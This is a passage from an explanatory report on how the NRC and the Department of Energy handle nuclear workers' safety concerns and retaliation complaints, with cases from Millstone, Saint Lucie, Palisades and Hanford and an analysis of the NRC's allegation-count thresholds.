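An ECP representative interviews the technician in private, writes down his concerns and asks what he would like to happen. She then has to separate his concern about the generator from his concerns about the people involved. A generator that nobody has tested may not work, so that concern goes into the plant's corrective action program, where she can enter it without his name. The control room operators should hear about it promptly, because they have to judge whether the generator could still perform its function.

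The false signature and the shift change mostly stay with the ECP. The NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), a procedure for inspecting how plants find and fix their own faults, tells inspectors that a program like the ECP may be a better place than the corrective action program for issues that don't affect the quality of equipment or work. Using the ECP also keeps the technician's complaint about his manager out of a database that many of his coworkers can read.

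The representative may investigate the complaint herself or bring in someone from outside the technician's department. She can interview the crew, compare the test record with the operating logs, and ask the manager why he changed the shifts. She can't issue subpoenas, and she works for the same company as everyone she interviews.

She should keep the technician's name confidential as far as she can. Even NRC inspectors who read ECP files must discuss them only with plant staff who have a right to see them. But the promise of confidentiality comes from his employer, and she, like the NRC's investigators, can't look into the shift change without revealing whose shift was changed.

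An employee concerns program (ECP) usually reports to a senior executive, such as the site vice president, and not to the managers whose departments produce most of the concerns. The program generally can't overrule a manager, but the vice president can. This arrangement works badly if the concern is about the vice president. A utility with several plants can send that complaint to its head office, where the investigators at least don't work for the vice president.

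At the end, the representative tells the technician what she found. He can go to the NRC if he is dissatisfied, or at any earlier point, without the ECP's permission.

An ECP can also take up complaints that no regulator would. For example, an operator might complain that her supervisor sighs whenever she reports a fault. The sighing breaks no rule, but after a few months she may stop reporting faults, and a good ECP would try to have somebody talk to the supervisor before then.

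If several operators complain about the same supervisor, ECP staff may be the first to notice the pattern. Under industry guidance on file with the NRC, plants should combine ECP data with inspection results, audits and other information when they monitor their safety culture. Managers then discuss what the combined information means. This works only if ECP staff can describe the pattern without exposing the people who complained, and if managers are willing to hear that they may be the cause.

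### Does a plant have to have one?

No NRC rule requires an employee concerns program (ECP), which is the alternative for people who are afraid to use the corrective action program. The corrective action program does have a legal basis, because a reactor licensee must have a way to identify and correct conditions that threaten quality.

The NRC's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) is a regulatory issue summary, which gives advice without creating requirements. The agency expects licensees to maintain a safety-conscious work environment and describes an ECP or an ombudsman as a useful alternative to the chain of command. It accepts that an ECP may not be practical for every licensee. That is reasonable, because some licensees are small firms that own a few radioactive gauges and might have no one independent of the owner to run an ECP.

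The agency's commissioners had asked for this guidance in 2003, telling staff to consult outsiders and identify best practices. According to the NRC's *Proposed Generic Communication; Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2004), the industry objected to the draft, arguing that the industry should write such guidance itself. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, had already published NEI 97-05, a set of tools for running an ECP that companies can adapt to their own sites. Both the NRC's guidance and NEI 97-05 are voluntary.

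The NRC still judges these programs. Its inspection procedure describes a good one as independent of line management's influence, able to take safety issues in confidence, and timely and effective in resolving them. Inspectors can record that a plant falls short, but they can't penalize it unless they also find a violation, such as retaliation against a particular worker.

### Millstone

The NRC once went much further, at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) attributes severe safety problems at Millstone and at Ohio's Davis-Besse plant to managers ignoring workers or retaliating against them.

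Northeast Utilities ran three reactors at Millstone. In 1992 George Galatis, one of its senior engineers, noticed a problem with how the company refuelled the oldest one. Workers were moving all the fuel out of the reactor into the spent fuel pool, a deep tank of water that keeps used fuel cool, but the plant's safety analysis assumed they would normally move about a third. They also sometimes started within days of shutdown, well before the fuel had cooled for as long as the analysis required.

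Fuel that has just left a reactor gives off a lot of heat. Galatis worried that if the cooling system failed while the pool held a full load of hot fuel, the water could boil. The practice also shortened refuelling, and a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so acting on his concern would have cost money.

Galatis spent about two years pressing the company to deal with the problem. The company had a program for nuclear safety concerns, but many workers distrusted it, and he found his colleagues increasingly hostile. He then took the matter to the NRC, whose staff had known for years that the plant was moving all its fuel and had not objected. In August 1995 he and We the People, a Massachusetts group that supported whistleblowers, formally petitioned the agency to act against the plant's licence.

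In March 1996 *Time* magazine put the story on its cover. By the end of that month all three Millstone reactors were shut down; the first had been down since a refuelling outage the previous November. By then the NRC and the company were finding many other places where the plant did not match its safety documents. In June the NRC decided that no Millstone reactor could restart without a vote of its commissioners.

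The NRC then issued two orders. The first, in August 1996, required an independent check of whether Northeast had corrected its design problems. The second, on 24 October, required Northeast to produce a plan for resolving the safety issues that workers raised and for protecting those who raised them. Northeast also had to hire an independent organization, subject to NRC approval, to oversee how it carried out the plan. It chose Little Harbor Consultants, which reported its findings to both Northeast and the NRC.

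To restart, Northeast had to show improvement in four areas:

- Workers were willing to raise concerns.
- Their ordinary managers dealt with those concerns properly.
- The ECP worked for people who did not want to go to a manager.
- Senior management could recognize a department where people were afraid, and do something about it.

These were hard to prove. The consultants interviewed workers repeatedly, and the NRC made its own assessment. The commissioners allowed the newest reactor to restart in June 1998 and a second in the spring of 1999. In 1998, Northeast decided to permanently close the oldest reactor, where Galatis had found the problem.

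No regulation required Northeast to have a healthy atmosphere, and none does now. The NRC could impose the oversight because it can change the conditions of a licence by order, and Northeast could not easily refuse with three idle reactors. But the agency acted only after one engineer had spent more than three years on the issue and a national magazine had taken it up. As at Peach Bottom a decade later, publicity seems to have prompted action after the confidential channels had failed.

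The NRC considered turning the lesson into a standard approach for all plants. It published a notice for comment that described the attributes of a healthy workplace, including a strong, independent quality assurance organization and management that encourages people to raise concerns. According to the NRC, the notice also proposed criteria for spotting a plant in decline and standard options for dealing with it. The proposal never became a rule. The agency still looks for plants in decline, but it uses inspections and a fairly simple count of allegations.

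### What inspectors look for

Throughout the year, NRC inspectors sample how a plant handles its own problems. Every three years, a team of generally two people takes a broader look, budgeted at 64 to 81 hours per site. Until at least 2013, the team came every two years.

Inspectors may also use one of their yearly in-depth reviews to examine whether people at the plant are afraid to raise concerns. Before deciding whom to interview, they should look at the ECP's records, the plant's own surveys, the allegations the NRC has received and the resident inspectors' views. They should mostly interview non-supervisors, from several departments and with varying experience, and include any contractors who have worked at the site for at least six months.

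The suggested questions are sensible. Inspectors can ask workers whether they feel free to raise concerns, whether they have seen a colleague suffer for doing so, and what happens when a concern threatens the schedule. They can also ask how workers feel about using the employee concerns program and whether they trust it to keep their concerns confidential. A frightened worker may not answer truthfully, but inspectors can compare answers from several people in the same department.

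The NRC also lists warning signs. One is a jump in allegations to, say, at least twice the industry average for the year. Another is a total well above the average for two consecutive years, perhaps more than three times as high. The procedure's figures are only examples, and inspectors can be concerned about a plant that meets neither.

### Counting allegations

For its annual review, the NRC uses a more exact test. It counts allegations from onsite sources, meaning current and former employees of the plant or its contractors. It also counts anonymous allegations, which it assumes come from onsite too. Someone who works at a plant and goes to the NRC may have tried the company's own channels and given up, or been afraid to try them. The agency learns little about the plant as a whole from one such person, but it might learn more from 15.

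Large sites produce more allegations simply because they have more people. The two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, for instance, had 38 onsite allegations in 2021, while they were under construction, and four in 2024. So the NRC compares each site with the median for operating plants and sets a higher threshold for larger sites. In 2024 the median was three, according to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*, which gives these results:

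| Size of site | Multiple of the median | Flagged in 2024 if above | Sites flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reactor, or fewer than 800 people | 2.25 | 6.75 | None |
| Two reactors, or 800 to 1,000 people | 3 | 9 | Saint Lucie (20), Quad Cities (11) |
| Three reactors, or more than 1,000 people | 4.5 | 13.5 | None |

NRC staff treat a flag only as a reason to look more closely at a site. They review the site's allegations by department and subject, talk to its ECP representatives and read recent inspection results. They also allow for temporary increases in the workforce, such as during a major repair.

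The median of three appears to leave out sites with no allegations. The report's table lists nine such sites for 2024, and counting them as zeros lowers the median to two. The threshold for a two-reactor site would then be six, and Sequoyah, a Tennessee Valley Authority plant with eight allegations, would have exceeded it. Three single-reactor plants, Columbia, Davis-Besse and Harris, would also have exceeded the threshold if the staff classified them by their number of reactors. The NRC would then have had six sites to review instead of two. Its method isn't wrong, but because the typical plant has only two or three allegations a year, the choice to leave out zeros can greatly change how many sites it reviews.

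The bigger weakness is that the test flags only high numbers of allegations. Seabrook in New Hampshire had one onsite allegation in the five years to 2024. A low count can reflect fear as well as contentment, as the NRC's 1994 review team recognized. NRC inspectors should treat a department that reports unusually few faults in its own corrective action program as a possible problem. Nothing comparable happens automatically when a plant produces no allegations, so the NRC has to rely on interviews to find out why.

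### Saint Lucie and Quad Cities

Onsite allegations rose from four in 2023 to 20 in 2024 at Saint Lucie, the Florida plant where most operators had become unwilling to raise safety concerns with their managers. Three quarters came from the licensee's own employees. The allegations included ten concerns about a chilling effect, the NRC's term for something that makes people think management is suppressing or discouraging safety concerns. Most of the plant's concerns came from operations, the department that runs the reactors.

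An inspection at Saint Lucie that finished in June 2024 shows how much the NRC's findings depend on whom it interviews. The team interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection and concluded that they felt free to raise concerns. But separate interviews in operations, led by a specialist in safety culture, revealed the fear of senior managers. The allegations can't prove that a department is in trouble, but they are very useful for deciding where to do interviews.

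Even among the 12 who said they felt free to speak, most were hesitant to take a nuclear safety concern to the ECP. Both the ECP and the NRC had noticed more concerns from operations, but the NRC had also received six complaints of discrimination, while the ECP had seen none. The NRC substantiated none of the six, but they suggest that employees who believed the plant had punished them did not trust the ECP with the complaint.

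Quad Cities, a two-reactor plant in Illinois, had 11 onsite allegations in 2024, up from three. More of them concerned security than any other subject. Only one person alleged a chilled environment, anonymously and in too little detail for the NRC to evaluate. In late 2024 inspectors interviewed 179 people at the plant, including people from security, individually and in groups. They judged the work environment adequate and found that the plant had dealt with the findings of the NRC's August 2023 inspection of that environment.

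Quad Cities' ECP was also receiving more nuclear safety concerns to investigate than the year before, and both it and the NRC had noticed a trend in the health physics department, which protects workers from radiation. This is more reassuring than the situation at Saint Lucie, because employees were using the internal channel as well as the external one. We can't tell from a rise in allegations alone whether employees are frightened, merely annoyed, or have learned to use every channel available, though comparing the concerns sent to the NRC with those sent to the ECP helps a little.

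Allegations fell to three at each plant in 2025, according to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* (2026). Inspectors had returned to Saint Lucie in December 2024 and March 2025, when they spoke to 29 people, mostly from operations, and found no new problems. Conditions therefore seem likely to have improved, although the people most disillusioned with the plant may also have left.

### A letter with no penalty

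When the NRC concludes that a workplace is chilled and needs to change, it typically sends the company a chilling effect letter, as it did for Watts Bar in 2016. In the letter, the agency describes what it found and asks what the company will do about it. The company pays no fine and can keep running the plant. But the letter is public, so the workers learn that the NRC believes them, and the company has to respond in view of its investors and neighbours.

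The NRC does not always send a chilling effect letter. In 2024 it confirmed a chilled environment at Saint Lucie but relied on follow-up inspections there, and it issued no chilling effect letters that year. The word "typically" gives the agency considerable discretion, so a worker who reads about another plant's letter can't assume that similar fears at her own plant would lead to one.

### Palisades

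Holtec International has been preparing to restart its Palisades plant in Michigan, which should become the first American reactor to return to service after closing for decommissioning.

In 2014, under a previous owner, 29 of the plant's security officers told the NRC they were not comfortable raising safety concerns because they feared retaliation from their supervisors. Michigan Public (2014) quoted an NRC spokeswoman as saying that a poor safety culture was not a regulatory violation, so the agency could take no enforcement action. Her main worry was that a poor safety culture might eventually affect the plant's performance.

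Allegations began to rise again during the restart work. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations from Onsite Sources by CY Received* (2026) lists two for Palisades in 2024 and eight in 2025. If the median in 2025 was three again, eight would exceed the threshold for a single-reactor site, though the NRC staff might reasonably have used a higher threshold because a restart project brings in many extra workers. An NRC table shows three more by the end of May 2026, and the June edition shows six. A later table reports 12 by the end of September, more than at any other operating plant, but that count may include a few from outside sources.

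On 20 July 2026 the NRC began a special inspection of the work environment at Palisades. It said routine inspections and "other avenues" had suggested a possible problem. Those avenues may well have included the allegations, but the agency did not say so. The three inspectors, including the manager of the NRC's safety culture program, finished on 3 September.

As a result, the NRC sent Holtec a letter on 13 October with its *Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Follow-up Inspection Report 05000255/2026010* (2026). Most people at Palisades felt free to raise nuclear safety concerns, but the NRC concluded that a chilled work environment existed in the supply chain and quality assurance departments. The inspectors found no violations. The acting head of the new chief reactor inspector's office signed the letter, so at least this part of the NRC's oversight has survived the 2026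 reorganization.

The agency also found that Palisades' leaders had had chances to notice the trouble themselves. The corrective action program, the ECP and other sources held relevant information, but whatever the plant had done about it had not worked. This failure differed from Saint Lucie's, where people avoided the ECP, because some of the warning signs at Palisades reached the program, or at least its files. An ECP can do its job fairly well and still achieve nothing if senior managers don't act on the information they get from it.

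The NRC asked Holtec to tell its workforce about the letter and to have an independent organization evaluate the environment for raising concerns. Before that starts, Holtec should send the agency a plan covering five points:

- what it will do immediately to make sure work is acceptable in the meantime;
- how the evaluators are independent of the departments involved;
- how it will check whether other departments have the same problem;
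- what corrective actions it will take and how it will measure whether they work;
- how it will address the effectiveness of the corrective action program and the ECP.

This resembles Millstone's outside oversight, but the NRC had given Northeast an order. Here it made a request, and it did not make the restart depend on the outcome. In the letter, the agency says it remains confident that the "isolated" problems will not harm the restart. Its reasons include independent verification of work, supervision, and cooperation between departments. The inspectors had also found that people throughout the plant followed procedures and knew to stop and ask when they were unsure.

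There is a good case for treating Palisades more gently than Millstone. The problem at Palisades involved two departments rather than the whole company, and inspectors found no safety problem comparable to the one in Millstone's fuel pool. Delaying a restart because a few employees were afraid might also make them unpopular with their coworkers. If a regulator stopped work whenever it heard that employees were afraid, every company would have a strong reason to keep its employees from talking.

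But fear is a particular problem in these departments, because supply chain staff help make sure the plant gets the parts it ordered, and quality assurance staff are largely there to tell other people when their work isn't good enough. The NRC's notice after Millstone listed strong, independent quality assurance as a mark of a healthy workplace. The agency is now relying partly on independent checks to make up for fear in a department that does independent checking. Also, "no violations" applies only to this inspection. In August, the NRC (2026) had cited two violations of very low safety significance at Palisades in a separate inspection report, and it linked one of them to how the plant finds and fixes problems.

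The restart has continued. Holtec began loading fuel at the end of August, but announced on 21 September that it had paused because a fuel assembly had tilted after workers set it in place. Three days after the letter, *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* (Combs, 2026) reported that the NRC would let Holtec retrieve the assembly. By 30 November, all the fuel was in and the reactor's lid was back on, according to *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (World Nuclear News, 2026).

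Holtec's plan was due on 12 November, and the NRC wanted to meet the company about two weeks after receiving it. Holtec does not appear to have announced a reply. The independent evaluation can start only once there is a plan, so Palisades could be running again before anyone finds out why its quality assurance staff are afraid to speak up.

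## How does the Department of Energy handle concerns at its own sites?

At Palisades, the NRC could have made the restart depend on fixing the work environment, because Holtec can't run a reactor without a licence. At most DOE sites, nobody outside the department has comparable power over the operator. DOE is the contractor's customer as well as its overseer, so if an employee raises a valid concern that is expensive to fix, DOE usually has to pay for the repair.

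### Contracts in place of a licence

DOE sets many of its safety requirements in internal directives called orders. An order binds DOE's own staff, but a contractor has to follow it only if it is in the contract. The contract for Fermilab, a DOE particle physics laboratory in Illinois, includes a list of these orders, and the one on employee concerns has been on it since DOE awarded the contract. A contract modification in March 2025 removed an order, and another in August 2026 added newer orders on quality assurance and facility safety. The NRC normally has to consult the public before it changes a regulation, but DOE and its contractor can change this list between themselves.

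If a contractor ignores an order, DOE can cut its fee, refuse to pay some of its costs or, in an extreme case, end the contract. DOE can also fine contractors for breaking its nuclear safety regulations. These are serious powers, but much of the harm from using them falls on DOE. Replacing a contractor delays DOE's own project, and few companies can run a site full of radioactive waste.

### Where a contractor's employee can go

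Suppose the technician who reported the missing generator test worked for a contractor at DOE's Hanford site. He could take his concern to the contractor's ECP or to one that DOE runs at its field offices and headquarters. The *DOE Employee Concerns Program* page lists a hotline and a postal address, and suggests a code name for anyone who wants to stay anonymous. DOE's program takes complaints about management as well as safety, so it is broader than the NRC's program.

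The governing directive is Rodriguez de Varela's *DOE O 442.1B, Department of Energy Employee Concerns Program* (2019), or Order 442.1B. It replaced a 2001 version and was still in Fermilab's contract in September 2026. According to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE Retools Employee Concerns Program* (2019), DOE dropped a requirement to let employees have someone other than their immediate supervisor examine their claims. This is a strange change, since employee concerns programs exist largely to let employees avoid their supervisor.

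DOE has not always followed the order. *The Department of Energy's Oversight of the Employee Concerns Program* (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2023) reports a survey of 65 federal and contractor ECP managers. Twelve said they had no approved program, at least three years after DOE adopted the order. One program office used a single plan for ten laboratories in different states, although the order lets offices share a program only if they are reasonably close together. DOE's ECP director had to report regularly on trends in employees' concerns, but nobody had completed one of these reports for about ten years.

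The inspectors blamed much of this on confusion about who was in charge. The ECP director had told managers that she was responsible for making sure all sites complied, but her own office said it was not responsible for overseeing the programs. DOE accepted all five of the inspectors' recommendations, including one to clarify these responsibilities.

DOE also lacked good figures on employee concerns. The contractors that run 16 of its 17 national laboratories emailed summaries of concerns in a spreadsheet instead of entering them directly into DOE's database. DOE would have struggled to use these figures the way the NRC uses its allegation counts, because it could not easily check whether a rise in concerns at one laboratory was real.

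An engineer who thinks a technical decision is unsafe can also file a differing professional opinion. The Department of Energy's order *Differing Professional Opinions for Technical Issues* (2011), last amended in 2016 and still in use in December 2025, covers only issues that could significantly affect the environment, safety or health. The engineer must first try to resolve the issue through routine processes. The process suits a dispute about a calculation, because nobody has to accuse anyone of misconduct. But by the time an engineer can use it, he has usually argued with his managers and lost, and they may already regard him as a nuisance.

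### Complaints of retaliation

If the Hanford contractor punished the technician, he could go to the Department of Labor under section 211 or use DOE's own procedure, known as Part 708. He generally can't use both for the same facts. He also can't file under Part 708 if he improperly disclosed classified information in raising his concern.

Under eCFR's *DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program*, a contractor employee has 90 days to complain, half the time section 211 allows. The protection is broader in some ways, covering reports of a substantial and specific danger to health or safety, whether or not anyone broke a rule, and reports of fraud and gross mismanagement. Its definition of retaliation includes intimidation and threats relating to employment, which goes further than section 211 as the NRC's judges read it in the Tennessee Valley Authority case.

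A contractor employee files a signed complaint with the head of the DOE field office that oversees the contract. The complaint can't be confidential, and the employer gets a copy. The head of the office can dismiss it, for example because it is late or plainly has no merit, and the employee then has ten days to appeal. So the official who decides whether the complaint proceeds is also responsible for the project it might discredit.

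A complaint that is not dismissed goes to DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals. An investigator normally has 60 days to write a report. An administrative judge should then hold a hearing within 90 days of the report, usually near the site. Witnesses testify under oath and are cross-examined. The technician and the company have the same burdens of proof as under section 211.

If the employee wins, the judge can order reinstatement, back pay and legal costs. The judge can also require the company to take the employee back while it appeals. A company that refuses to obey the final decision may lose some reimbursement from DOE, or its contract.

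The hearings office is separate from the field office, which is a safeguard. But the investigator, the judge and the official who hears the appeal all work for DOE, and the Secretary of Energy can revise the result in extraordinary circumstances.

DOE has recently trimmed these rules and may let them lapse. Its *Revisions to the Office of Hearings and Appeals Procedural Regulations* (2025) deleted a statement encouraging mediation because DOE considered the statement unnecessary. A judge may still recommend mediation but can't require it.

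In May 2026 DOE issued *Zero-Based Regulating*, a rule that would have made many regulations expire on set dates unless the secretary extended them. Part 708 would have expired after one year, and several rules on classified information and site security after five. DOE exempted its main nuclear safety regulations, partly because the government's accident liability cover for contractors depends on them.

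DOE withdrew the rule because of critical comments on 9 July, four days before it was due to take effect, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). An identical proposal was still pending at that point, with no date for a decision. eCFR's *Investigation, Hearing, and Decision Process* shows that Part 708 was still in force in August.

### An adviser without a licence to withhold

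Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988 to scrutinize DOE's weapons sites from outside the department. GAO noted in 2025 that the board is the only federal agency that independently checks whether DOE adequately protects the public at about 100 defense nuclear facilities. By law, the board should have five members, all experts in nuclear safety.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can investigate, hold hearings and send formal recommendations to the Secretary of Energy, but it can't fine a contractor or close a plant. DOE doesn't have to follow a recommendation but must respond to it publicly, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 36 No. 38*. The Board also runs a safety allegations program, which takes concerns from the public and from DOE and contractor employees.

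### Walter Tamosaitis and the Hanford treatment plant

Hanford has about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste, mostly left from making plutonium for nuclear weapons. In 2001 the contractor Bechtel National began building the Waste Treatment Plant to turn much of it into glass. Walter Tamosaitis worked for URS, a major subcontractor, as an engineering manager on the project.

Tamosaitis worried that the vessels might mix the waste too weakly. Solids could then settle at the bottom, where they might trap flammable hydrogen or collect enough plutonium to start a chain reaction. Parts of the plant would become too radioactive for people to enter and repair, so the designers needed to get the mixing right before the plant opened.

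By the summer of 2010, Bechtel was trying to show that it had resolved the mixing problem. Tamosaitis questioned whether Bechtel had met a contract milestone that earned it a bonus of several million dollars. URS then reassigned him to a basement cubicle with no meaningful work, according to his lawyer in EHS Today's *Safety Board Says Hanford Site Has 'Atmosphere Adverse' to Safety* (2011).

He wrote to the Board on 16 July 2010. The Board investigated and sent the Secretary of Energy a formal recommendation on 9 June 2011. It had found a chilled atmosphere at the project and concluded that both DOE and contractor managers suppressed technical dissent. DNFSB's *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2011) warned that the project's safety culture had "a substantial probability of jeopardizing" the safe treatment of the waste.

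In Parsons's (2012) summary, the Board recommended that DOE's top leadership take charge of correcting the safety culture, that DOE find out whether other projects had the same problem, and that it review Tamosaitis's removal and current treatment without turning the review into a legal fight.

DOE asked to see the Board's investigative files, then accepted the recommendation on 30 June while disputing some of the findings. It produced an implementation plan that December. The Board did not close the matter until July 2019, when its chairman wrote that DOE had adequately addressed the underlying causes, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2019).

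Tamosaitis had good reason to question the milestone. In 2012 DOE stopped construction of the part of the plant meant to prepare the most radioactive waste, because engineers still had not resolved several technical problems, including the mixing.

He had also complained to the Department of Labor under section 211. When the department did not decide within a year, he took the case to federal court. URS argued, among other things, that it had moved him because Bechtel told it to. The trial judge ruled for the company without a trial, but in 2014 a federal appeals court revived the case against URS and held that he was entitled to a jury trial. The appeals court left DOE out of the case on procedural grounds. URS, which had laid him off in 2013, settled for $4.1 million in 2015 without admitting wrongdoing. He had sued Bechtel separately in state court and lost.

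The Board took less than a year to confirm publicly that the project had a problem. But it could not give Tamosaitis his job back, and he waited five years for a settlement. An employee without his persistence or his lawyer would probably have given up.

### The Hanford Concerns Council

In 1994 a group that included whistleblowers' advocates and a Hanford contractor also set up the Hanford Joint Council to try to settle such disputes before they reached court. The council, which the Hanford Concerns Council later succeeded, brought together advocates, senior contractor managers and neutral members under an independent chair.

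The council took a case only if both the employee and the company agreed. Its members looked into the safety concern and the damage to the employee's career together, and tried to agree on a solution to both. Participating contractors generally committed in advance to carry out the council's unanimous recommendations. Because the company's own managers sat on the council, no recommendation could be unanimous if they opposed it.

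This suits many cases better than the NRC's system, which splits a report like the technician's between several offices and the Department of Labor. An engineer like Tamosaitis might have got both an expert review of the mixing and a real job. Advocates also make it harder for a company to pressure a lone employee into a cheap settlement.

However, an employee can't use such a council if the employer won't join, and a company that expects to win in court, or to outlast the employee there, has little reason to do so. Outsiders also can't easily judge how well the council worked, because it handled relatively few cases and kept the details confidential.

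### What GAO found in 2016

GAO's *Whistleblower Protections Need Strengthening* (2016) draws on 87 DOE whistleblower case files, DOE's assessments of safety culture, and interviews with officials at headquarters and ten of the largest sites. The case files can't show how many people never complained, but the assessments offered some evidence about them.

Independent reviewers had found problems with the environment for raising concerns. Contractors that assessed themselves often used poor methods and tended to report a more open workplace. In some of their surveys only about 5 percent of employees responded, and contractor officials told GAO that some employees doubted the surveys were anonymous. Frightened employees were presumably among the least likely to respond, so the surveys would have made the workplace look more open than it was. DOE nonetheless planned no more independent assessments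 and intended to rely on the contractors' self-assessments.

GAO also found that Part 708 was difficult to use without a lawyer. DOE dismissed one complaint as too vague. The employee gave more detail on appeal, but DOE treated this as a recharacterization of events and rejected the appeal. The DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals now publishes a guide, with a sample complaint, for people who represent themselves.

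DOE had rarely punished contractors for retaliation, issuing two violation notices in 20 years. In 2013 it decided that it lacked the authority to enforce a key part of its policy against retaliation over nuclear safety, although it had enforced that part before. It had also not defined what counted as evidence of a chilled work environment.

One contractor had fired Sandra Black, allegedly for cooperating with GAO's review. Black had run the ECP at DOE's Savannah River site in South Carolina. She spoke at a press conference that senators held about the report, according to POGO's *GAO Report Confirms DOE has Failed to Protect Whistleblowers*. Her firing must have discouraged other employees, who could reasonably doubt that the program would protect them if its own manager was not safe.

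### What DOE has changed since

DOE has implemented four of the report's six recommendations, according to GAO. In January 2017 it amended its enforcement rules to make clear it can fine a contractor for retaliation over nuclear safety. Its enforcement staff now check Department of Labor complaints and court decisions every quarter for cases they should pursue.

DOE's power to fine depends on the ban on retaliation in Part 708. If DOE lets Part 708 expire, it may still have the power to fine but no rule to enforce with it. Employees would still have section 211 and a separate law under which DOE's inspector general investigates retaliation. Congress passed that law as a pilot and made it permanent in December 2016. GAO thought the pilot might be easier to use without a lawyer.

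DOE also told its contracting staff that a company isn't necessarily entitled to have the government repay its costs of fighting a whistleblower, even if it wins, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. This may be one of the more useful changes, because a contractor that expects DOE to cover its legal fees can afford to litigate for years, while the employee has to pay their own.

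Some of the other changes are less convincing. GAO accepted a 2018 policy as defining how DOE should deal with a contractor that creates a chilled workplace, but the policy relies on measures DOE already had, such as performance reviews and contract enforcement. GAO also accepted DOE's assurance that its health and safety office checks whether contractors' ECPs are independent of management, though that office told the inspector general's team that it was not responsible for overseeing the programs.

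GAO's recommendation for regular, independent measurement of whether contractor employees are willing to speak up is still open after a decade, though DOE has made progress. Its internal assessment office has reviewed safety culture surveys at several sites, found significant weaknesses in how the sites designed and analysed them, and planned to publish the lessons in 2026. Even if these reviews improve the contractors' surveys, they don't provide the independent measurement GAO recommended.

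The Board, the outside body that helped Tamosaitis, needs three members for a quorum and has not had that many since early 2025. When Thomas Summers's term ended that October, Patricia Lee became the only member, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). The Spokesman-Review reported that the Board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations after a year without a quorum. The DNFSB's *Press Releases* page showed no new member as of April 2026, so the Board has probably lost that power.

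Before leaving, Summers delegated some powers to the Board's staff, including the power to require reports from DOE, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*. An engineer at Hanford can therefore still write to the Board, and its staff can still ask DOE difficult questions. But the staff probably can't issue another recommendation like the one in 2011, which the Secretary of Energy had to answer publicly.

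### Reactors that DOE authorizes

DOE's employee concerns channels may soon matter to more people, because the department has begun to authorize privately developed reactors that would once have needed an NRC licence. In May 2025 President Trump ordered DOE to set up a pilot program for test reactors outside its national laboratories. The order aimed for at least three to achieve a self-sustaining chain reaction by 4 July 2026. DOE chose 11 projects in August 2025.

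A worker at one of these reactors would find it hard to tell which protections apply, because the existing rules are written mostly for employees of NRC licensees or of contractors at DOE sites.

| Route | Whom it covers | A worker at a DOE-authorized test reactor |
|---|---|---|
| NRC allegation program | Licensees, licence applicants, and their contractors and vendors | Probably outside it, unless the company is also seeking an NRC licence and the concern relates to that |
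| DOE's ECP | Employees of DOE and of contractors and subcontractors carrying out its mission | Probably the natural place to report, though a company that is not a DOE contractor may not fit |
| Part 708 | Employees of contractors whose work directly relates to a DOE-owned or -leased site | Doubtful if the reactor is on private land |
| Section 211 | Among others, NRC licence applicants and DOE contractors with federal accident liability cover | Depends on the company's agreement with DOE and whether it has applied to the NRC |
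| The Safety Board | Defense nuclear facilities | Outside it |

The worker could call DOE's hotline, and DOE staff would probably listen. But a right to report is not much use if the worker can't tell whether the company is allowed to fire him for it. DOE could fix most of this problem by requiring each company, as a condition of authorization, to accept Part 708 and tell its workers where to report concerns.

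That would still leave DOE judging concerns about reactors that it selected and wants running. Its channels can still be useful despite this conflict of interest. DOE has good reason to welcome a report that a contractor is overcharging it, or that a part is cheap to replace now and will be expensive later. Its staff are also much closer to the work than those of any outside agency, and can change a contractor's instructions without waiting for an inspection.

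A concern like Tamosaitis's is hard to handle because taking it seriously means admitting that the project is late. It can be dismissed even when everyone acts in good faith. A manager who has promised a milestone may sincerely think the engineer is being too cautious, and the people who hear the appeal may have made promises of their own. A good ECP can reduce this problem, but someone without a stake in the schedule also needs the power to examine the concern and require the department to respond. The Board did that at Hanford, but it has no jurisdiction over the new test reactors, and it would need at least two more members before it could do the same for another engineer at Hanford.

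## How well have the nuclear programs worked?

A program for reporting safety concerns should find hazards early, handle reports promptly, protect the people who report from harm, and leave them willing to report again. DOE has too little reliable data for anyone to judge its programs by these standards. The NRC has decades of figures, but they mostly cover the number of reports and how staff handled them.

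### What the counts show

From 2020 to 2024, the NRC received between 170 and 270 allegations a year. The NRC's trends report describes a decline that began in 2015 and reversed in 2021. The total was 268 in 2023 and 261 in 2024.

Over those five years, the NRC substantiated about 22 percent of reactor concerns, with yearly rates between 18 and 26 percent. The average for materials licensees was 47 percent. One likely reason for the gap is that concerns about materials are often easier to check. If a customer reports a website for selling radioactive gunsights without a licence, the NRC can look up the seller. At reactors, the largest category of concerns is retaliation, which the NRC rarely confirms.

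A rate much higher than 22 percent could be a bad sign, because it might mean that people came forward only when they were certain. Confirmed reports do lead to action. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response* lists roughly 130 allegations about operating reactors between January 2022 and June 2026 that the agency confirmed and followed with a violation, an order or a similar step. They involved about 40 sites, and River Bend in Louisiana had the most, with 11. One step can cover several allegations, so the number of separate problems is probably smaller.

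These figures leave out concerns that nobody raised, and they include wrongly rejected reports as unsubstantiated ones. The guards' letter about Peach Bottom would have been recorded as three unsubstantiated concerns if a television station had not obtained a video.

The rates also don't measure how serious the confirmed problems were. In a hypothetical example from Lochbaum, a plant with 20 confirmed allegations, all about late paperwork, has worse statistics than a plant with only two, even though one of those two is that workers have duct-taped the reactor's lid in place.

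The NRC does not appear to have published a trends report for 2025. The newest report on its *Allegations Annual Reports* page covers 2024, though the agency last updated that page in July 2025. It has kept publishing tables of allegations by site.

### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

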